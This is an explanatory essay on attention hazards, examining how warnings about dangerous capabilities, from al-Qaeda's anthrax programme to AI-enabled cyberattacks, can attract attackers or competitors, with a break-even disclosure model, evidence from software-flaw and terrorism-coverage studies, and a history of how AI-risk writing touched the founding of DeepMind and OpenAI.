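# Attention Hazards from Publicizing Dangerous AI Capabilities and Risks

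## What an attention hazard is

An attention hazard is a risk that someone creates by drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of ways that true information can do harm. The concept matters for artificial intelligence because the people who know most about what AI systems can do, such as developers, safety researchers and government evaluators, often have to decide whether to tell others about a dangerous capability. Publicizing it may attract imitators as well as help.

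### The 1999 message

The clearest documented example probably concerns biological weapons. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote about biological and chemical weapons to Muhammad Atif, head of the group's military committee. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, CTC Sentinel) reproduces the text, which came from one of two computers that Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said the computers came from Atif's office, and a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used a computer the Journal bought (Taipei Times,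 2002).

The following month, the two men started a programme code-named "Yogurt" with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. For comparison, another of the recovered files, quoted in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), is a complaint to a subordinate about a $756 mobile-phone bill.

Al-Qaeda's first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, looked in Europe for a disease-causing strain of anthrax, failed to get one, and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree took over and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar. The invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory, and the group never used the weapon it was trying to make.

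Al-Qaeda did not have a biological weapon, but accounts differ on how close it came to making one. Milton Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, calls the work "incompetent in the extreme" and says the group never obtained a dangerous strain. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led the US government's inquiry into al-Qaeda's weapons work, believes that it did obtain one but, according to the Deccan Herald, had apparently not turned it into a weapon when the scientists fled. The official US review of 2005, the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, described the programme as extensive, well organized and further along than analysts had thought, but left open how reliable the reports of success were. The commission also judged that al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons.

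The message is good evidence of motive because Zawahiri wrote it privately to a colleague while the two were planning the work, and he had no obvious reason to flatter or frighten American officials. It shows that one of the programme's two founders believed Western alarm had drawn his attention to the subject. It cannot show the counterfactual effect of that alarm, which is the difference between what al-Qaeda did and what it would have done without it.

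There are several rival explanations. George Tenet, a former CIA director, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) traces the programme to a "longstanding ambition", and bin Laden had already called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* raises another possible motive, frustration with a stalled nuclear effort. Zawahiri's remark about simple manufacture also fits somewhat poorly with how al-Qaeda's leaders usually chose weapons. According to Mowatt-Larssen's *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, they picked whatever would best destroy their intended target, however hard it was to get.

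Leitenberg concludes from the message that "severely overheated" American discussion "specifically provoked" the effort, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one document. Pita and Gunaratna suggest more cautiously in their CTC Sentinel article that Zawahiri's "enemy" was possibly William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. The rival accounts are also compatible. A group that already wanted weapons of mass destruction, and had watched Aum Shinrikyo use one, could still have needed somebody to draw its attention to biological weapons. The message supports that narrower claim fairly well.

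### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom's broadest term is *information hazard*, a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. For example, accurate information about when a family will be away gives a burglar a better chance of robbing their house. Bostrom then sorts these hazards by what passes from one person to another.

A *data hazard* is a risk that comes from spreading specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from spreading a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The bare news that somebody has succeeded is also an idea hazard, because others can infer from it that their own effort is likely to succeed.

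An *attention hazard* can arise without new data or ideas. Bostrom observes that if a country's public discussion of defence concentrates on viral attack, an adversary may infer that viruses are a more promising field than chemical weapons or ordinary explosives. This could happen even if every fact in the discussion had been in textbooks for years.

The same statement can be a different kind of hazard for different listeners. The first announcement that an AI system has found flaws in banking software gives a new idea to someone who had never imagined this was possible, but only reminds someone who knew it was possible and had given it no further thought. The classification therefore depends on what the audience already knows and is thinking about, which the speaker usually has to guess.

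Bostrom restricts his definitions to true information, so the Zawahiri case does not fit them perfectly. Zawahiri's attention was drawn by the claim that such weapons are simple to produce. Leitenberg considers much of what US officials said on that point distorted and misleading, and al-Qaeda's two years of difficulty seem to support him. An exaggerated warning can apparently attract attention as well as an accurate one can. It may do less damage, since it sends the adversary towards a project he cannot finish, but speakers cannot responsibly count on that.

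### How a warning shortens the search

According to Bostrom, repetition matters because there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary cannot investigate them all. Judging even one takes time and some expertise, because he has to find out what it would require, whether he could manage it and how much damage it would do. Defenders have usually done part of this work already, often with better information. When they announce which threats worry them most, the adversary can go straight to those.

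Suppose, as an illustration, that a group can think of 200 methods, that exactly one suits its means, and that it needs a month to assess each. If it assesses them in random order, it will find the right one after about 100 months on average. A credible warning that narrows the field to five methods would cut the average to three months, even if it revealed no technical details.

In practice, few groups would search for 100 months. Terrorists mostly use guns, vehicles and other proven methods because these are easy, as Peter Bergen points out in CTC Sentinel (2026). The larger effect of a warning may be to make them consider a new method at all.

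Bostrom notes that the better defenders become at focusing on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. The fact that information is already public does not fully justify publicizing it further, because a fact in an obscure journal sits among thousands of others, and each further discussion makes it easier to notice. Bostrom suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how promising it is. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt deliberately left out citations to hazardous work that was already public, on the grounds that each citation does a little harm and the harms accumulate.

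Publicity helps adversaries less if they could have found the insight themselves. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that a few highly capable adversaries will probably discover an easy insight on their own, so defenders lose little by sharing it widely. Sharing it is riskier when there are many unskilled adversaries, because many of them would never have had the insight otherwise.

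Choosing a method is also only the first stage. Someone who settles on anthrax still has to obtain, produce and spread it, and Pita and Gunaratna note in CTC Sentinel that even the American and Soviet state programmes, with large teams of specialists, ran into serious trouble. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, and its sarin attack killed 13 people. When the later stages are this hard, shortening the search for a method may change very little. These stages are much easier in computer security, where a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program, as Lewis and colleagues remark. Bergen worries that AI and synthetic biology will lower the barriers that defeated earlier groups. If they do, pointing people towards biological weapons would become more dangerous than it was in 1999.

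### Four things an announcement can convey

The statement "This AI system can do something dangerous" can contain up to four separate pieces of news, and a speaker may be able to convey some of them without the others.

An announcement can reveal that a capability is possible, which matters most to people who have the skill to attempt it but doubted they would succeed. Many possible methods are not worth an attacker's trouble, and he can learn which ones are from statements about how much damage they could do. An announcement may also reveal that a rival is pursuing the capability, which gives a competitor a reason to hurry even if he learns nothing about the technology. Finally, it may disclose that defences are weak, from which an attacker learns that he has an opportunity and perhaps that it will not last.

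Zawahiri touched on all four in his message, mentioning simple manufacture, destructive power no less than that of nuclear weapons, the enemy's interest since before the First World War, and the difficulty of defence. He attributed only the point about manufacture to the enemy's public worrying, and listed the rest as facts that the book emphasized.

A recent example from AI shows how easily the four can occur together. In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials about Mythos, an unreleased model. According to the report, the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Readers learned that AI agents could break into corporate, government and municipal systems with little human help, which covers possibility and potency and suggests that the defences are weak. They also learned that OpenAI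 and other large companies would soon release models with similar abilities. Anthropic had warned a small number of officials, and the news report made the substance of that warning public.

### Three audiences who may respond

Attackers, who want to cause harm, are the audience people usually have in mind. They benefit most from news about potency and weak defences, but they vary greatly in what they can do. Lewis and colleagues note that the same information may be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state but harmless in those of a would-be bioterrorist.

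Commercial competitors can add to the danger without bad intentions. Bostrom distinguishes *enemy hazard*, in which information strengthens someone who threatens us, from what might be called competitiveness hazard, in which it strengthens a rival. His example is another job applicant who knew more and got the job. An AI company that reads about a competitor's alarming new model may see a product it lacks and build something similar for legitimate customers. Any added danger comes from having more such systems, sooner, and perhaps with less care taken over each. Commercial competitors respond far more to news about what is possible and what their rivals are doing than to news about weak defences.

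States can be attackers and competitors at once, with much larger budgets than other actors of either kind. They also read meaning into statements that were never meant as advertisements, and even a promise not to use a weapon can raise their interest in it. When governments publicly renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took it as a sign that the Western powers considered such weapons useful. According to Lewis and colleagues, this inspired Japan's own programme, whose weapons it used in the Second World War. They describe the case in a single sentence, and it calls for the same caution about causes as Zawahiri's message.

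A state may also race because it believes others are racing. Bostrom describes a country that already leads in military technology and introduces new weapons faster than it needs to. If secrets leak sooner when the gap is wide, the country may gain no lasting advantage and only bring everyone to more destructive weapons earlier. Unlike the other two audiences, states can also regulate, fund defences and negotiate limits, and a warning may prompt them to do any of these.

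### Why people warn anyway

Defenders, like attackers, have to work out which threats are real. A hospital has thousands of possible weaknesses and a limited budget. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces a summary of the warning, in which the companies singled out hospitals and water treatment plants and explained that AI was making sophisticated attack skills cheaper. Attackers could use all of this information. But a hospital board that heard only "please improve your security" would have little reason to spend money this year instead of next, and nobody can brief every hospital and waterworks in private.

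Voters and regulators depend on publicity even more heavily. Legislators rarely impose costs on an industry for reasons they can't explain to the public, and citizens can't press for rules against a danger they haven't heard about, so decisions about secret dangers are left to insiders. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the chief source of many insiders' power. Bostrom adds that outsiders often have good reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy. An AI company that keeps quiet about a dangerous capability may be protecting the public or protecting itself from regulation, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

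Silence also creates safety risks. Lewis and colleagues point out that people who do not know about a danger can run into it by accident, and that secrecy hinders those who would otherwise prepare a response. They cite a 2001 paper in which an Australian team reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that the paper would help someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox. Some experts thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

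A lack of public discussion also does not mean that attackers are idle. The WMD Commission found that US analysts had been largely unaware of the extent of al-Qaeda's biological research until documents turned up during the war in Afghanistan. Bergen, writing about the attacks of 11 September 2001, recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Senior officials had discounted a stream of classified warnings that spring and summer.

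Bostrom tentatively agrees. He accepts that studying a risk could do more harm than good, but writes that "one likes to believe" such efforts reduce the risk on balance. In many cases, he writes, the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. He offers no measurements to support this expectation. Leitenberg would dispute it for bioterrorism, where he thinks the alarm encouraged terrorists and misdirected defenders, who received $57 billion in US budget authority after 2001 while vaccines against ordinary diseases ran short. The benefits of a warning therefore need evidence just as the harms do, and the balance depends on how many attackers and defenders a particular statement would influence.

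Someone who decides to stay silent also has to keep others from noticing the silence. In a Streisand effect, an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's "rather dull" memoir *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who discovers that his enemy is concealing an idea may reasonably infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it than he would have after any public warning.

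## How to estimate whether a warning will draw in new actors

Someone deciding whether to publish a warning needs to know how much defenders must improve to outweigh any extra attempts it provokes. A simple model can calculate this for any set of assumptions. The values below are illustrative, and a publisher should replace them with estimates for the case at hand.

### A break-even model

Take a fixed group of actors who have the skill and resources to attempt a certain kind of attack. The model has four inputs:

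- u is the share of these actors who are unaware that the attack is possible.
- r is the share of the unaware actors whom the warning reaches.
- m is the factor by which the warning multiplies attempts among everyone who is aware.
- d is the share by which each attempt's chance of success falls because defenders act on the warning.

Before the warning, a share 1 − u of the actors is aware. The warning adds ur to that share. If all aware actors make attempts at the same rate, the total number of attempts grows by the factor

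A = (1 − u + ur)m / (1 − u).

Each attempt then succeeds only 1 − d times as often as before, so expected harm changes by the factor A(1 − d). The warning reduces expected harm when d is greater than 1 − 1/A, or in full:

d > 1 − (1 − u) / ((1 − u + ur)m).

| Situation | u | r | m | Growth in attempts | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most actors unaware | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 180% | 64% |
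| Most actors aware | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Most aware, slightly more interested | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 12% | 11% |
| Most aware, twice as interested | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 104% | 51% |

In the first row, 10 of every 100 capable actors know about the attack. The warning reaches 18 of the other 90, so attempts nearly triple, and defenders must cut the success rate by about 64% to keep successful attacks from increasing. In the second row, 90 actors already know and the warning reaches only two more, so almost any useful response by defenders would justify the warning.

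The input r measures the idea hazard, and m measures the attention hazard proper. No additional people become aware between the second and third rows, but a 10% rise in attempts among those already aware raises the required improvement from about 2% to about 11%. A publisher who argues that "everyone already knows" is therefore addressing only r and still assuming that m is close to 1. That assumption may be reasonable for states and firms that already treat AI as a priority, but it is harder to defend for people who have heard of an attack and never seriously considered it. A warning could also push m below 1, for example by persuading attackers that defenders are now watching.

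*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) presents an earlier model of this kind for attacks on flawed software. In it, publication immediately raises the share of attackers who know about a flaw, while the share of vulnerable machines falls gradually as users protect themselves. An attacker acts only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of obtaining attack code. Better defences therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as their success, so m and d are not really independent. The paper concludes that theory alone cannot determine whether the increase in informed attackers or the decrease in vulnerable machines has the larger effect.

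### Corrections to the model

The formula assumes that, without the warning, unaware actors would never learn of the idea. Some would discover it independently, and from then on the warning makes no difference to what they know. Suppose half of the remaining unaware actors discover it each year. In the case where most actors start out unaware, defenders would then need to cut success by about 27% for the warning to break even over one year, and by about 11% over three years, instead of 64%. This assumes that the defenders' improvement starts at once and lasts, which is optimistic.

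The rate of rediscovery varies a lot. Undisclosed software flaws can go undetected for years, according to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), an article about a RAND Corporation analysis of more than 200 such flaws. A general idea, such as using an AI model to look for flaws, probably occurs to people much sooner, because anyone with access to a model can try it. For this reason alone, publishers should be more reluctant to reveal an obscure technique than a general idea.

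The formula also counts every actor equally. Suppose 100 unskilled groups know about a method and each would cause one unit of expected harm. A warning then attracts one expert team that would cause 50 units. The number of aware actors rises by 1%, but expected harm rises by half, and defenders must cut attackers' success rate by a third to compensate. A better definition of u is the share of the total capacity for harm held by unaware actors. This correction often works against the previous one, because skilled actors do more damage if a warning attracts them but, as Lewis and colleagues argued about biotechnology, are also the most likely to find an easy insight without help.

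New attempts do not always add to the total harm, since they may replace attacks that would have hurt more people. The formula also compares a public warning with silence, when the real alternative may be a private briefing. If a private briefing would halve the success rate without informing any attackers, a public warning in the first case would have to cut the rate by 82% to be the better choice.

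### Attacks after the disclosure of software flaws

Computer security has better data than most fields on how attackers respond to publicity, because attacks leave records and each published flaw has a disclosure date. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched older download records to find when those files first appeared. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws for an average of 312 days before the public knew about them. Most of these early attacks were small, with 15 of the 18 flaws each used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

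After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, which corresponds roughly to A in the model. To keep successful attacks from increasing, defenders have to halve the success rate if attempts double, and cut it by 99.999% if attempts rise 100,000-fold. Patches (software updates that remove a flaw) might achieve the larger cut on the machines that install them, but not across the whole internet.

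The larger numbers are hard to take literally because Bilge and Dumitras used different measures before and after disclosure, counting downloads of malicious files before and antivirus detections afterwards. They also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, so some of the growth might have happened anyway as successful attack code spread among criminals. Attackers were already using all 18 flaws before disclosure, whereas a disclosed AI capability may be one that no attacker has yet tried. The study is strong evidence that attacks often multiply after disclosure, but weak evidence of how much they increase.

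Arora and colleagues used software flaws that were still secret as a comparison group. They recorded attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They then matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen flaws, both secret and public. Publishing a flaw added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day compared with keeping it secret. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day.

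The size of this effect is very uncertain, although its direction fits the 2012 study. The result averages eight comparisons between successive periods, and the first three, all from the winter of 2002–03, account for the whole increase. Each of those three is too noisy to distinguish from zero, and the other five range from −0.31 to 0.15. A regression on the same data, which allowed for lasting differences between flaws, estimated the effect of publication at only about 0.11 attacks a day. Across all the periods, attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws.

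*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, compares software flaws that the discoverer announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately to the software's maker or to security companies. The dataset contains 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review, and the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's course notes on the paper. Immediate publication led to earlier attacks that reached more firms. Those attacks also ended sooner, apparently because defenders reacted faster too, so the total number of attacks was about the same.

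Neither group of flaws stayed secret, so this comparison does not measure the effect of disclosure itself. It does reveal a weakness in using a single value for d, because defenders' success in the third month does not help firms that attackers reach in the first week. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that immediate disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws appeared at the same time, possibly because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. If so, d depends partly on what else defenders are dealing with when a warning arrives.

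### How quickly attackers use public exploit code

In its annual threat-hunting report, published in August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) examined attacks it had observed between January and June on flaws with a published proof of concept, meaning code that demonstrates how to exploit the flaw. It found that 88% of this exploitation took place within 48 hours of the code's release.

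The 88% figure covers only cases in which attackers used published exploit code, so it does not measure how much of the published code they use. Suppose researchers publish code for 1,000 flaws and attackers use the code for 50 of them, 44 within two days. The 88% figure would be correct even though 95% of the code went unused. CrowdStrike's press release of 3 August and the accompanying blog post do not specify whether the percentage counts flaws, victims or separate attacks.

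Other data suggest that most flaws never attract attackers. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) cites an estimate that attackers have been observed exploiting only 2% of published flaws. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found public exploit code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, for 2.5% of catalogued flaws, though these are not necessarily the same flaws. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of a project that uses advanced AI for defence, many flaws with public exploit code are never used in attacks, and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

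Early activity also includes people who are only experimenting. When a researcher published code for a flaw in the Linux operating system on 29 April 2026, CrowdStrike saw widespread use of it the next day, but about 94% of events in the first 24 hours looked like testing based on the public code. Some early users were real attackers, and the company detected activity linked to Belarus a little over 20 hours after disclosure.

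The speed itself is believable. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* found that the gap between a flaw's publication and the first exploit code on GitHub has narrowed each year. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reviews older measurements, including Householder and colleagues' study of 3,164 flaws with public exploit code. The median time until the code appeared was 2 days, but the mean was 91 because some code appeared much later. Another study in the review covered 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023. Attackers had used 97 of them before disclosure, so publicity cannot have first alerted attackers to those flaws.

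This suggests that the model's r is close to 1 among professional attackers who monitor new flaws, at least when code is available. It provides little evidence about m. CrowdStrike notes that the trend began before the most advanced AI models existed, so the 88% figure isn't evidence of AI's effect either. However, the company expects AI to shorten the delay further by speeding up the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits.

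How far these findings apply to AI depends on what the publisher releases. A working method for getting a model to write malicious software resembles exploit code because it gives attackers something to copy and the developer something specific to block, so it is reasonable to expect both to respond quickly. The findings apply much less to a general statement that a model can find software flaws. Exploit code is a data hazard as well as an attention hazard because it reduces the work an attacker has to do, while someone who reads a general statement still has to do all of it. The increases seen after software disclosures are therefore probably larger than those that general warnings about AI would cause.

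Software is also unusually easy to defend, because a patch can close a flaw completely. No comparable patch exists for a population's vulnerability to a new pathogen, and persuading thousands of hospitals to replace old equipment takes years. A high value of A in computer security therefore doesn't justify assuming an equally high d elsewhere, and for biological capabilities d is likely to be weaker than A.

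### News coverage and later terrorist attacks

Terrorism research offers a more direct estimate of m because it studies people who already know how to attack. In *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, Jetter (2017) studied 61,132 attack days in 201 countries between 1970 and 2012. An attack day was a day on which a particular country suffered at least one terrorist attack. He measured attention as the number of New York Times articles naming the country that day, minus the country's usual number. The outcome was the number of attacks in the same country over the following week.

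A simple correlation between coverage and attacks would be misleading, because a worsening conflict can increase both. Jetter needed something that changed coverage without otherwise affecting terrorists, so used single-day natural disasters in the United States. A storm in Tennessee can push an attack in Iraq out of the newspaper, but is unlikely to influence insurgents there in any other way. On attack days without such a disaster, coverage was 1.03 articles above normal and 5.04 attacks followed within a week, compared with 0.37 articles and 3.84 attacks on days with one.

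After adjusting for the country, the date, the type of attack and recent violence, Jetter estimated that one additional article led to about 1.4 more attacks in the following week. A more cautious calculation gave a lower bound of 0.63. He found no sign that terrorists merely postponed attacks when coverage was low, since the number of attacks did not rise above normal over the next 60 days.

An average attack day was followed by about five attacks within a week, so 1.4 additional attacks would correspond to an m of about 1.28, and 0.63 to about 1.13. To compensate, defenders would have to reduce the success rate by about 22% or 11%, respectively. These conversions are rough, but they show that the earlier value of 1.1 is not excessive.

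The study has important weaknesses. An ordinary regression on the same data that didn't use the disasters found no reliable link between coverage and attacks. Jetter plausibly attributes this to the biases that the disasters were meant to remove, but the conclusion still depends heavily on the method. Only 2.5% of the observations coincided with a disaster. An article naming Iraq may also have nothing to do with terrorism. Perhaps most importantly, a large American disaster also crowds out coverage on television and in other newspapers, so the estimated effect of "one article" probably includes the effect of that lost coverage.

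Jetter (2017), in *Terrorism and the Media*, found a similar result when he compared al-Qaeda's attacks with American television news from September 2001 to the end of 2015. He used deaths from disasters worldwide as the source of variation in coverage. One minute about al-Qaeda in a 30-minute programme led to about one more attack by the group in the following week. The group normally carried out two to three a week. The agreement is encouraging, although the two studies share an author, a database of attacks and a basic strategy.

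Applying these results to AI requires more caution than applying the software results. Coverage rewards terrorists with the audience they want for an attack that has already happened, whereas a warning draws attention to an attack that could happen. Most people who might misuse an AI model for fraud or espionage would prefer to go unnoticed. Jetter mentions research by Durante and Zhuravskaya on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict suggesting that governments may choose to attack when the world's attention is elsewhere, in which case attention would lower m. The studies also concern established groups using familiar methods, so they cannot show how many newcomers a warning would attract. They probably apply best to people who want notoriety, such as an extremist who hopes to be the first to commit an attack with AI, and for other actors they show only that m can exceed 1.

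### What to record before and after a warning

Because the borrowed figures are so uncertain, publishers should try to measure the effects of their own warnings. An AI developer is in the best position to do this because it can see how people use its models. Before publication, it should write down its estimates of u, r, m and d so that it cannot adjust them later to fit the outcome. It can then compare them with the following records.

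| Input | What to record | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| u | Attempts and online discussion before the warning | Careful actors leave few traces |
| r | Users who make their first attempt after the warning | Old users may open new accounts |
| m | Attempts per user among those already active | Use of AI may be growing generally |
| d | Share of attempts that succeed, and share of defenders who have acted | Successful attacks are harder to detect |

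Separating first-time users from those already active is particularly useful because it distinguishes the idea hazard from the attention hazard. A first attempt is still ambiguous, since the user may have known about the method for years. The Linux case also shows why it helps to separate researchers and curious users from likely attackers. If 94% of new requests are harmless tests, a tenfold rise in the total could mean anything from no change in attacks to a serious increase.

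Publishers should also record several dates, such as those of the warning, the first public tool or recipe, and the first confirmed misuse. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* does this for software flaws, using the dates of public disclosure, the first exploit code and the first public evidence of a real attack. It then separates attacks that began before disclosure from those that began within a fixed number of days afterwards. Misuse before the warning is evidence that u was lower than it seemed. If the news leaks, as it did with Anthropic's private briefings about Mythos, publishers should use the date of the leak as the publication date.

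The detection method has to be the same before and after the warning. After a warning, staff look harder for the problem and build better tools to find it, so the number of detected attempts may rise even if the real number does not. Bilge and Dumitras used knowledge gained after disclosure to search records from before it. An AI developer could partly solve the problem in a similar way, by running its newest detector over stored records from both periods. It would have to keep those records long enough, which may conflict with its privacy promises to users.

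A comparison group is just as important. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed, serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. If attacks doubled after a publisher's warning that year, the publisher might have blamed the warning for a general trend. A developer could track several similar capabilities that it has not publicized and check whether attempts to use them also rise. If it has several comparable findings to release, it could publish them weeks apart in random order, using the later ones as controls for the earlier ones. This would be ethical only if the delay left no one exposed to urgent danger.

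Publishers can also use chance variation in news coverage, as Jetter did. Some warnings get little coverage because they appear on the day of an unrelated disaster. If similar warnings published on quiet days are followed by more attempts, the difference is evidence of the effect of attention, provided the publisher did not choose the dates with coverage in mind. A single developer would probably have too few cases, but several could pool theirs.

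Detecting a small effect takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in attempts, a developer would need roughly 1,600 attempts in each of the two periods, even if attempts occurred independently. News stories make them cluster, so the real number is higher. At 20 attempts a month, a 10% rise would be two more, which is well within normal variation. The developer would also need to keep counting for a long time. Given Householder's median of 2 days and mean of 91, a publisher who stopped after a month would capture the typical response but miss much of the tail.

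Common misuse, such as fraud and simple hacking, may produce enough cases for this sort of analysis, but biological attacks will not. A single expert team that starts work because of a warning also would not show up in any count of attempts. For such dangers, a publisher can measure how defenders respond, for instance by counting the laboratories that tighten their checks on orders for genetic material, but has to estimate the number of attackers by judgement.

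## Whether writing about AI risk helped to start the leading laboratories

Warnings about AI risk may have prompted a few capable teams to found the leading AI companies. The founding of these companies is unusually well documented because Elon Musk sued his co-founders at OpenAI, and the lawsuit made much of their private correspondence public.

The accusation concerns a small group of writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, argued for years that AI more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity. Bostrom made a similar case to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). Their critics, some of whom share their fears, say these warnings convinced ambitious people that such AI was possible and that whoever built it first would be enormously powerful. The idea was not new, since the mathematician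 I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If the accusation is right, the warnings did harm mostly by drawing attention to this idea, and the people who acted on it were competitors rather than attackers.

Writing about AI risk could have helped a company to start by persuading its founders, introducing them to funders, or bringing in money or staff. Evidence that it did one of these things does not show that the company would not have started without it, because the founders might have got the same help from someone else a little later.

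### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Sebastian Mallaby describes their first funding in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company. As Millicosm's *Book Review* summarizes it, Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for seed capital, and Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, an investor who had already donated to the institute, and Thiel invested. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis giving a talk beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010, which dates the trip to that month. Keach Hagey gives a similar account of the introduction in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

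This is strong evidence that an introduction was made but weak evidence that anyone was persuaded, because Hassabis and Legg already had a plan and were looking for funding. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted by *Book review*, a review of the same history on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Legg was clearly closer to that crowd, since he knew where to take Hassabis.

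It is harder to judge whether DeepMind needed Thiel. According to the LessWrong review, he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the company was so contrarian, which suggests that few other investors would have been. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. If it was mainstream by then, he was hard to replace for only about two years. But the reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of AI in 2012, and DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 partly because it had trouble raising money.

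Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who credits Yudkowsky's essays with convincing him of the danger, also invested in DeepMind. Accounts of his role often exaggerate it, and he corrected one in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He took no part in the first funding round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google reportedly bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, so the stake would have been worth roughly $4 million to $6.5 million. Nothing in the record suggests that DeepMind would have failed without Tallinn, although a small investor can matter if his money arrives at a difficult time or encourages others to invest.

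By 2014 Google, Facebook and Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, were all trying to buy it. Mallaby thinks Musk may have prompted Google's interest by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The AI-risk writers therefore probably helped DeepMind most in its first two years, mainly by introducing its founders to Thiel.

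### OpenAI

OpenAI is different because the danger of AI was central to its founders' reasons for starting it. In February 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book. On 25 May he sent Musk the email that began the project. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which LessWrong's head, Oliver Habryka, compiled from court exhibits and OpenAI's publications.

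Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator. Musk answered two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. The plan was for a group of seven to ten people to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

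Altman reasoned that AI would be enormously consequential, that nobody could stop it, and that the current leader should not be the one to build it. Writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued at length for the first point. Altman added the other two, and Yudkowsky strongly disagreed with his conclusion. For anyone planning to publish a warning, the most useful detail in this history is probably that Altman accepted the warning that AI was dangerous and still decided to build it. He was also responding to the news that a rival was ahead.

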